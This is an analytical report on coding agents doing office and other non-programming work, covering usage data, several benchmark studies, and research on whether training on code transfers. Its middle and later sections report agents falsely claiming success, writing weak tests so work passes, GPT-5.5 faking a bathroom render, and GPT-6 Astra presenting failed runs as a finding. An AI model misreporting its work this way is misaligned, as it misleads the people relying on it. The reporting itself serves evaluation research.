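Cowork provides better evidence about office work because Anthropic built it for people who don't program. The Decoder reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, across more than 600,000 organisations. Of the sessions, 33.4% were for business processes and operations, such as combining scattered status updates or reconciling spreadsheets, and 16.4% were for drafts, slides and other content. Anthropic calls these two categories "the work around the work" because nearly every office job involves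 such tasks but they are few people's main responsibility. The categories describe tasks rather than the people doing them, so an unknown number of the users may be programmers.

People seem to hand over more of a task when they use Claude Code. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code sessions with conversations in Cowork and the ordinary chatbot, which it grouped together. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users also run the most capable models more often, but Anthropic still found greater autonomy when it compared sessions using the same model. Some of the difference may arise because people who choose a programming tool for writing work differently from other users.

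The same report shows why guessing people's jobs from their tasks is risky. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

Use of OpenAI's agents has grown quickly since the company launched ChatGPT Work in early July. By July 21, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users, nearly twice as many as at the start of the month (鲍, *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*). By the company's developer conference on September 29, they had more than 35 million weekly users (新浪网, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company, so about 3% of them were using one of the two agents.

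Non-programmers may well be the majority of those 35 million, since most of the growth followed the launch of a product for office work, but the total doesn't separate the two products or the kinds of user. Whether all 35 million are using a coding agent depends partly on how the term is defined. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), the same harness runs Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. Someone who asks ChatGPT Work to summarise a contract is therefore using the same harness as programmers, even if the agent writes no code for them.

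### Who checks the companies' figures?

In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, a June article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) objected that every number in the Codex study comes from OpenAI. The study isn't an outside check, even though some of its authors have university posts. One of them, Aaron Chatterji, also works for OpenAI, and two others, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, contributed as paid contractors.

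The figures may still be right. The companies have logs of what people did, which are better evidence than survey answers, and both studies include results that a marketing department might have left out, such as the tiny share of individuals who use Codex. But outsiders can't rerun the classifiers on the original transcripts. They also can't find out what happened to the work afterwards, and Anthropic says it can't either, so a script that somebody used every month and one they deleted the next day may both count as successes.

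Some researchers have used other data, but much of it is about programmers. SWE-chat, which Johnston and colleagues cite, is a public collection of coding-agent sessions by open-source developers. It shows that these users often have to correct the agent, but it can't show how well coding agents work for people in other jobs, such as accountants.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, 6% in public health and 4% in education. Respondents with typically male names used coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names.

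Almost all the agent users (97%) had AI write code to analyse data. Most social scientists don't write software for a living, but many have written statistical scripts for years, so they are hard to classify as either programmers or non-programmers. Economists' experience with such scripts may help explain why they started using coding agents sooner than education researchers did.

The agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but they hadn't submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that the agents may not have caused the difference, since early adopters may already have been more productive. It is running an experiment that gives some researchers access to Claude Code, which should provide a better estimate of the agents' effect.

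This survey isn't independent either. Anthropic ran it and recruited people by offering access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted researchers who were already curious about AI. But the question about regular use covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used only a desktop app such as Cowork. Other methods can give very different numbers. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* puts public use at no more than 3.4% in any field, but that count would miss researchers who keep their code private.

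## How well do coding agents perform on work that is not programming?

Usage logs record what people ask coding agents to do, but not how well the agents do it, so researchers test them on questions with known answers or have experts judge the results. In these tests, access to a shell helps most models solve mathematics problems and follow precise instructions, but it hardly helps with medical questions. Coding agents handle simple office jobs well. They make more mistakes on jobs with many interacting rules, and they often report success despite those mistakes. In July 2026, the best agent completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% in October 2025.

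### Six fields, with and without a sandbox

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave seven models the same questions twice. The models first answered directly, then worked in a sandbox with Python, some scientific libraries and internet access. In the sandbox, each model had three tools, for running shell commands, editing files and ending the attempt. The prompt told the model to calculate with programs instead of in words and to explore freely, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the sandbox and these instructions. Because a model could have searched the web for the answers, the researchers reworded the questions and read a sample of the attempts.

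The questions came from existing benchmarks and included 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 650 undergraduate physics problems, 450 chemistry questions and 500 expert-level medical questions. Another 100 questions were about sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and 300 tasks tested whether a model could follow exact instructions, such as a required length. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the sandbox.

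| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
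| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Only two of the six larger models, Claude and DeepSeek, gained in all six fields, although the paper's abstract says that strong models do. The other four each got worse in one field. Averaged over the six models, the gain was 8.2 points in maths, about five each in physics and in following exact instructions, 4.3 in chemistry and 2.0 on long documents. In biomedicine, the average fell by 0.4 points. Many of the smaller differences could be chance. For example, GPT-5's half-point gain in chemistry is about two questions out of 450. Its loss in biomedicine, 34 questions out of 500, is less likely to be chance.

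The larger gains mostly came on tasks where a program could do something that models do badly without running code. One task asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. Models read and write tokens, which makes it hard for them to count characters. In the sandbox, a model wrote a program that combined sentence templates and found 363 sets that met both conditions. In chemistry, a model needed the molecular structures of compounds that the question only named, so it installed a library that converts names to structures, after the first library it tried failed to load.

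Medical questions involved less of this kind of work. The larger models made their shortest attempts on them, averaging 6.5 turns. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models didn't make full use of the computer. A program may also be little help in deciding which of several diagnoses best fits a patient. Neither explanation shows why GPT-5 got worse.

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did worse with the sandbox in four of the six fields. It averaged 23.7 turns, compared with 12.6 for the others, but calculation, file work and the use of outside resources each accounted for less than 3% of its turns. A shell is therefore useful only to a model that can already use one with some competence.

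Some of the gains may come from extra computing. DeepSeek's average token use on exact instructions rose from 2,400 to 14,900 per task, so it had many more chances to catch a mistake. But Kimi's maths score went up while its token use fell from 25,700 to 14,900, so extra computing can't be the whole explanation.

### What moving the documents into files did

For the long-document questions, Cheng and colleagues also ran the sandbox with the documents in the prompt. Storing the documents in files looks far better than putting them in the prompt, but comparing the results with the scores without a sandbox leads to a different assessment.

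| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, documents in the prompt | 60.5 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 47.6 |
| Sandbox, documents in the prompt | 11.9 | 16.8 | 66.3 | 35.6 |
| Sandbox, documents in files | 61.8 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 49.6 |

With a sandbox, Claude scores 50 points higher when the documents are stored as files than when they are in the prompt. But its score with files is only 1.3 points higher than when it reads the documents without a sandbox, so almost all of the 50-point difference comes from how poorly Claude does with both a long prompt and a sandbox. One possible cause is that each sandbox attempt was limited to 131,072 tokens and the documents alone used most of them, though that wouldn't explain why GPT-5 was unaffected.

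The reduction in tokens is much clearer. With files, DeepSeek used 25,400 tokens per question instead of 90,300, and Qwen3-Coder used 12,900 instead of 102,900.

### Training on software or on reading

Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to test whether Qwen3-4B could learn to work in the sandbox, and which training tasks would help most. They trained one version on software engineering tasks, one on maths problems, and two on general reading tasks, with questions about material such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. One of the reading versions had the text in its prompt, while the other had to find it in files, often among unrelated ones.

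The scores below are for the sandbox. None of the training tasks came from the tests.

| Training tasks | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Exact instructions | Average of the six | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 25.6 | 49.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software | 36.5 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Maths | 51.0 | 31.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 34.1 | 15.2 |
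| Reading, text in the prompt | 37.7 | 26.4 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 15.1 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| Reading, text in files | 53.3 | 30.3 | 63.3 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 12.8 |

Practice on software tasks produced the model that was best at programming, but it raised the average in the other six fields by only 0.2 points, while reading from files raised it by ten. This counts against the idea that practice on repositories makes a model generally capable, though the comparison has some limits.

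Much of what the model learned from the reading tasks was probably how to use this particular sandbox to answer a question. The untrained model scored 46.0 in maths without the sandbox and 32.5 with it, so 13.5 points of its later 20.8-point gain only brought it back to its score without the sandbox. After training, it took an average of seven turns instead of 23.7. When Cheng and colleagues tested the models without the sandbox, the one trained on reading from files scored only 1.5 points higher than the untrained model, averaged over the six fields, and the software-trained model scored 0.5 points higher. The reading tasks also ended the way the test questions did, with an answer saved in a file, whereas a software task ends with a changed repository.

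Software tasks may also have been too hard for such a small model to learn much from. It solved only 11.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training, and a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Qwen3-Coder, which was already good at using a sandbox, gained much less from reading practice, an average of 2.3 points, nearly all of it on long documents. Cheng and colleagues didn't train that model on software tasks for comparison, so the result may not hold for models of the size companies sell.

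### OpenHands-Versa

Unlike exam questions, most jobs involve websites, attachments and other people, and an agent that can only run code may be unable to reach some of these. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a minimal set of tools that would cover most of this work.

OpenHands-Versa extends OpenHands, a coding agent that already had a shell, Python, a file editor and a text-only web browser. The extended agent also gets screenshots of web pages with every button and link labelled. It can query a search engine through an API, which avoids the tests that websites use to block bots, and convert PDFs, slides and other files into text. Every ten steps, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and plan what comes next. The agent was identical for all three benchmarks.

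GAIA consists of questions that require searching the web and reading files. In SWE-Bench Multimodal, the agent fixes bugs in JavaScript projects, many of which come with a picture of the problem. In TheAgentCompany, the agent works at a simulated software company with an internal chat system, shared files and simulated colleagues. The first row of the table gives the best earlier agent whose code was public.

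| Agent | GAIA | SWE-Bench Multimodal | TheAgentCompany, fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 49.83% | 25.34% | 24.00% |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.21% | 31.72% | 26.29% |
| OpenHands-Versa with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.16% | 31.33% | 30.86% |
| OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.16% | 34.43% | 33.14% |

Soni and colleagues report that OpenHands-Versa, which adds new tools to the coding agent OpenHands, beat the best earlier agents by 9.1 points on SWE-Bench Multimodal, 1.3 on GAIA and 9.1 on TheAgentCompany. Comparing it with plain OpenHands is more informative, because only the agent changes. The new tools added 14 points on GAIA and 4.6 on TheAgentCompany, but made no real difference to bug fixing on SWE-Bench Multimodal. Plain OpenHands already beat the earlier bug-fixing agents, which used older models. The agent that OpenHands-Versa beat on TheAgentCompany,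 which the paper calls a specialist, was an older version of OpenHands.

The specialist that failed most clearly was OWL, a team of agents that solved 58.18% of the public GAIA questions but completed only 4% of the tasks at the simulated company. But OWL used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and an earlier OpenHands using GPT-4o completed only 8.6% of the tasks, so most of the 29-point gap between OWL and OpenHands-Versa seems to come from the models. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026) go too far in the published version when they conclude that specialist agents "provide no practical benefit" in these areas. Other systems on the GAIA leaderboard, whose makers hadn't published their methods, had reached 77%, and even the choice of search service moved OpenHands-Versa's score on the public questions from 57% to 64%.

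The logs also show that a coding agent doesn't necessarily work through code. At the simulated company, OpenHands-Versa mostly used the browser, and on GAIA, 40% of its tool calls were searches. It used code for tasks such as downloading a file or doing a calculation.

Many of the agent's mistakes involved stopping too early or failing to stop. When asked to copy every issue marked "In Progress" from one project tracker to another, it copied some and quit. It also got stuck in loops on the company's file-sharing site. When fixing bugs, it often wrote a few tests that didn't cover the problem and treated the task as finished once they passed.

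### A company in Odoo, run from a shell

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at their highest reasoning settings, with a shell as their only tool. The agents worked with a fictional company in Odoo, an open-source program that businesses use for sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records. Each agent got the database login, a folder to work in and short examples of five kinds of record. It got no manual, so it had to work out the rest by writing scripts and reading their output.

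In one task, a customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days and has a budget of $12,000. Another customer needs 30 within ten days for $9,000. The company wants a gross margin of at least 25% and the lowest procurement cost, and the agent may not raise the list price. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. If 45 chairs are in stock, the factory has to make 25 more. Odoo would accept a plan that serves either customer first, but the factory has ten days to make those chairs if the first customer is served first, and only seven if the second is.

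When the agent finished, a verifier compared the database with the correct final state. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records properly and followed the company's policies.

With Claude, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order, choosing the cheapest supplier or issuing an invoice. That is impressive for an agent with no tools made for Odoo, and supports the claim that code is a useful interface. Ivanov and colleagues then tested Claude and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The harder ones involved at least five decisions and five constraints. As the scenarios got harder, the agent's plans first became needlessly expensive and then began to break the rules. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower.

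One company policy was to order only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a filter that counted a supplier as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. This filter would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio firm called Baker & Sons. The Python code runs without an error, so the agent would not learn from the output that it had broken the policy.

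In another case, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It decided that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge location, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. The damaged boards were in the warehouse with the others. The agent also gave an employee scattered days off although the policy required consecutive ones, and it sometimes looked up the rules on margins and delivery times and then ignored them. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had completed the task correctly.

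### Are business mistakes silent?

Ivanov and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the feedback the agent gets. Odoo returns an error if a script uses a field that doesn't exist, but it records an order from a supplier in the wrong country, because it checks whether an entry is valid, not whether it follows company policy. They also suggest that training on code makes the overconfidence worse, because models learn from tests and error messages to treat a task as done once the script runs. They liken this to reward hacking.

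The first part fits the supplier filter and the scattered holiday very well, but the fridge less well. The user had just said that there were damaged boards, so a search that found none was a warning, and the agent explained it away. GPT-5's results are also a problem for a simple version of the explanation, since its failed calls to Odoo were visible and still lowered its scores. And silent feedback can explain why the agent didn't notice the bad filter, but not why it wrote the filter when the country was in the database.

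Mistakes can go unnoticed in programming too. OpenHands-Versa stopped early on JavaScript bugs because its own weak tests had passed, and thousands of wrong patches have passed the official tests of SWE-bench. So the important distinction seems to be whether anything checks for a mistake. Mistakes in business work go unchecked more often because companies seldom write their policies as tests.

Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the agent a program that lists policy violations before it reports back, and seeing whether false reports become rarer. Ivanov and colleagues didn't run this test. They also didn't compare models with more and less training on code, so their suggestion about training is a guess. The study is also small, with two models from 2025 and at most a few dozen scenarios.

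If this account of the feedback is right, part of the problem is easy to fix. After placing its orders, an agent could print each supplier's country and each order's margin, so a Canadian supplier would be visible in the output. Checking that a plan is the cheapest possible is harder, because the agent would have to compare it with the alternatives.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on jobs that people have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and some software development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, says the median project involved about 11.5 hours of work and was worth $200. People compare the agent's files with those of the professional who did the job, and the agent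 succeeds if its work is at least as good.

In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best agent at the test's launch succeeded on 2.5%.

This is an unusually direct test of coding agents on non-programming work, because the Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in Codex. The testers added a tool for controlling the screen and installed more than 30 professional applications, so the agents worked partly through code and partly through clicks. Each had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for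 Fable 5, which costs more per token. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects better harnesses as well as better models.

One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

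The faked bathroom also shows why people still have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.25%. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, which takes the same skills the agents lack.

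The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took professionals longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks that a skilled person does quickly.

### Offices, laboratories and simulated workdays

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews RLI and two other tests of non-programming work, APEX-Agents and OpenAI's GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to track practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is and whom to ask about it, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do the whole job. GDPval also isn't much help in judging the newest models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra,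 according to an October article by EconoTimes (2026).

The research group Epoch AI instead tested models on its own jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Their work met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

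The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered, hard-to-read chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphics. But Epoch had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates it. Removing tasks once a model can do them keeps the average down, so the 65% somewhat understates what the models can do at Epoch. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees.

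Scientific data analysis is closer to what coding agents are built for, since most of it is done with scripts. Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues tested agents on 106 short problems in epigenomics, the study of chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. GPT-5.5 passed 45.0% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 39.9% in Codex, a difference that could be due to chance. No combination of model and harness passed half of its attempts. These results suggest that skill with scripts isn't enough when the hard part is deciding how to treat the data.

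OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work done through a computer's screen, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. These scores probably include partial credit, because other researchers found that GPT-6 Astra fully completed only about a third of the tasks.

Current models' scores differ widely on two newer tests. ORGWorld resembles TheAgentCompany in that agents work through simulated nine-hour days and have to follow an organisation's rules. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. GDPx covers fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that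 the best model scored only 12% when the test launched on November 2. The two scores measure different things, and neither isolates how much the agents achieved through code.

GDPx also includes software engineering, and the best model for professional work in general isn't necessarily the best at programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was leading overall but doing badly at software engineering.

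### Old failures in newer models

Models newer than those in the Odoo study still falsely report success. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a separate test, Epoch asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one published by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye (2026) conclude in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate this work but will claim that it can.

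The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents overrate their own work and seldom review it critically. It reports that adding the critic improved results, which gives some support to Ivanov and colleagues' view that missing feedback is part of the problem. But the critic can't remove the problem if it is as easily misled as the AI judge was.

Agents also still take shortcuts that only look right. GPT-5.5's bathroom is a more elaborate and possibly more deliberate case than the supplier filter, but in both the agent replaced what the client wanted with something easier to produce. Agents were still ignoring rules in mid-2026, when forgotten constraints were among the main causes of failure on OSWorld 2.0.

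Navigating unfamiliar software, by contrast, has become much less of an obstacle. In 2025, OpenHands-Versa could get stuck looking for a PDF on a file-sharing site, and GPT-5 struggled to call Odoo correctly. GPT-6 Astra, at Epoch, mainly had trouble designing experiments and interpreting the results. But none of the newer tests repeats the Odoo scenarios, so they can't show how often a current model would still pick American suppliers by name.

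## Does training on code improve a model at other work?

Training on code sometimes improves a model at other work, but experiments haven't found a reliable general benefit. In one study, small models that read code in pretraining got better at reasoning. In a much larger study, code lowered maths scores by taking the place of other material. Reinforcement learning on code improved maths in one experiment and hurt it in another, and at DeepSeek it did little to improve tool use. One of the clearest recent gains was from other work to code, when a model that had practised office work got better at fixing software.

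### What would count as transfer

To test whether practice at fixing bugs makes a model better at bookkeeping, a company could train one copy of the model on software repositories and another, for just as long, on something unrelated such as chess. It would then give both copies the same bookkeeping tasks in the same harness. If the copy trained on code did better, and neither had practised bookkeeping during the extra training, the training on code would have transferred to bookkeeping.

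Many experiments leave the second copy of the model untrained, which saves compute but shows only whether practice on code is better than no practice. Almost any reinforcement learning might teach a model to think for longer or to put its answer where the grader expects it, so gains of that kind are weak evidence that code in particular helps.

The popularity of coding agents among non-programmers does not show that training on code improves a model at other work. General pretraining, the harness, or training on office tasks could also explain it, and developers may have mixed such tasks in with the code. DeepSeek, for example, combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning.

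### Code in pretraining

Developers include code in pretraining even for models that aren't meant to program. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code's share of the pretraining data rose from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3. When the paper first appeared in August 2024, the belief that code improves a model's general ability rested mostly on practitioners' impressions.

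They trained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One model was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion that were 90% text, and scored 8.8% higher than the first on tests of reasoning in ordinary language. A third started on an even mix of code and text before moving to text, and scored 8.2% higher than the first. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

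Starting on code improved the model's reasoning but weakened its factual knowledge. On factual questions, the model that started on an even mix of code and text scored 21% higher than the code-first model and 4.1% higher than the text-only model, so the code-first model scored about 14% below the text-only one.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, criticise earlier comparisons of finished models, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. Developers make the code version by training the ordinary one further, so it has read more data of any kind. Petty and colleagues instead trained 374-million-parameter models on controlled mixtures. In one series the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. In the other, the text stayed at 132 billion tokens and the code came on top. If code makes up a fraction m of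 the mixture, the total is then

132 / (1 − m) billion tokens,

or 264 billion when half of it is code. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals, to separate the effect of code from that of more reading.

Training on code helped models with arithmetic and with turning sentences into formal notation. In one such task, the model reads "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" and must write an expression marking the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. But more code in training could make a model worse at tasks about grammar, word forms and facts about the world.

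In the largest of these studies, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) assembled ten trillion tokens and separated programs from pages that mix code with explanation, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites. They trained one model on everything and another on data in which they replaced the programs with more of all the other material.

The model with programs was much better at programming, but it scored 14.38% lower on maths on average, with larger losses on harder tests. It scored 0.4% higher on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, but 22.64% lower on MATH and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench. It was about 2% worse on two tests of common sense.

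Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to what each study counts as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup languages such as HTML and Markdown, which made up a fifth of the code used to train their code-first model. A web page in HTML is mostly ordinary writing with formatting instructions around it, so a model can learn facts and arguments from it. Zhao and colleagues kept pages that mix code and ordinary writing, such as tutorials, in the training data for both of their models, so they measured what programs add when a model is already trained on such pages.

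Because the total amount of training data was fixed, the model without programs was trained on more maths, so their result doesn't mean that programs damage mathematical reasoning. A developer with a fixed amount of training data faces the same trade-off, but one who can add code without removing anything is closer to Petty and colleagues' second series.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for maths texts that resemble code. They trained a simple classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 of other material, then ran it on their maths data. The texts it picked tended to set out their steps, cases and checks explicitly. Replacing some of the ordinary maths with these texts raised maths scores by 17.56% on average and lowered programming scores by about 1%. Explicit structure may therefore be what helps, whether or not the text is a program. But the selected texts were also about five times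 as long as those in the original maths set, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of length.

### Reinforcement learning on code

The most encouraging result comes from *SWE-RL* (2025), which describes training Llama-3.3-70B on real GitHub issues. The verifier compared the text of the model's patch with the human one, without running any tests. It gave a reward between 0 and 1 for similarity, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format. The researchers then tested the model on other tasks, alongside a version trained on worked examples of issues, general coding and dialogue.

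| Test | Before | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Maths, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Maths, other formats accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

The maths score rose by 10.5 points under strict grading, but by only 2.8 when the grader also accepted answers in another common format. So most of the apparent gain came from writing answers in the required format. The rest may well be real improvement, since the trained model also broke maths problems into parts and considered alternatives, as it did with bugs. General knowledge barely changed. The experiment didn't include a copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on another subject, so it can't show whether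 the remaining gain came from the code or from the extra practice at reasoning.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on code improved coding but worsened maths. Maths worsened more in a model that had only been pretrained than in one already trained to follow instructions. SWE-RL also started from an instruction-trained model, which might explain part of the difference between the two papers' results. Training on logic puzzles improved maths but harmed coding.

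DeepSeek's comparison is closer to the work of a general agent. DeepSeek took an intermediate version of V3.2, from before reinforcement learning, and trained it only on synthetic errands such as the Hangzhou trip. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports large gains on three tests of tool use (τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe). DeepSeek had trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reinforcement learning only on code and search, which had not improved its results on those tests.

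However, V3.2-Exp was an earlier model from a different training run, so the two models may have differed in more than their practice tasks. The errands also resemble the tests, because both give the model predefined functions for looking things up or changing records. Practice with many invented tools could help a model use unfamiliar tools without making it better at planning or at judging results. Still, the comparison is decent evidence that practice with code and search wasn't enough, which fits the sandbox study, where software practice barely helped a small model in other fields.

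### From office work to software

The training-data company Surge AI tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software engineering. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that used documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web pages and other tools, and none of the tasks was software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the software result, and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of tests. Both papers describe the same training run, so they are not independent evidence.

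The model first trained on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained on the same tasks using reinforcement learning with partial credit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (function calls) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
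| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, a gain of 5.8 percentage points is about 42 tasks. Ritchie and colleagues count 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that it failed about 35 that the original model had solved. If training had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The improvement on these tasks is unlikely to be luck, though a second training run might give a larger or smaller gain. On Terminal-Bench, the difference is only two or three tasks out of 89.

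The trained model also worked differently on software. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and more often kept editing after a test passed. It looked things up about as often as before but reread less. Its patches added 112 lines on average, down from 416.

The training included no software engineering, but it still involved some programming skills. Mehta and colleagues list terminals and shell commands among the tools in the office tasks. Kimi K2.6 may also have learned its working habits partly from code, and the worked examples could then have passed them on. The training also rewarded effort directly. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. The researchers didn't try the training without this reward, so some of the improvement may come from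 the model giving up less often.

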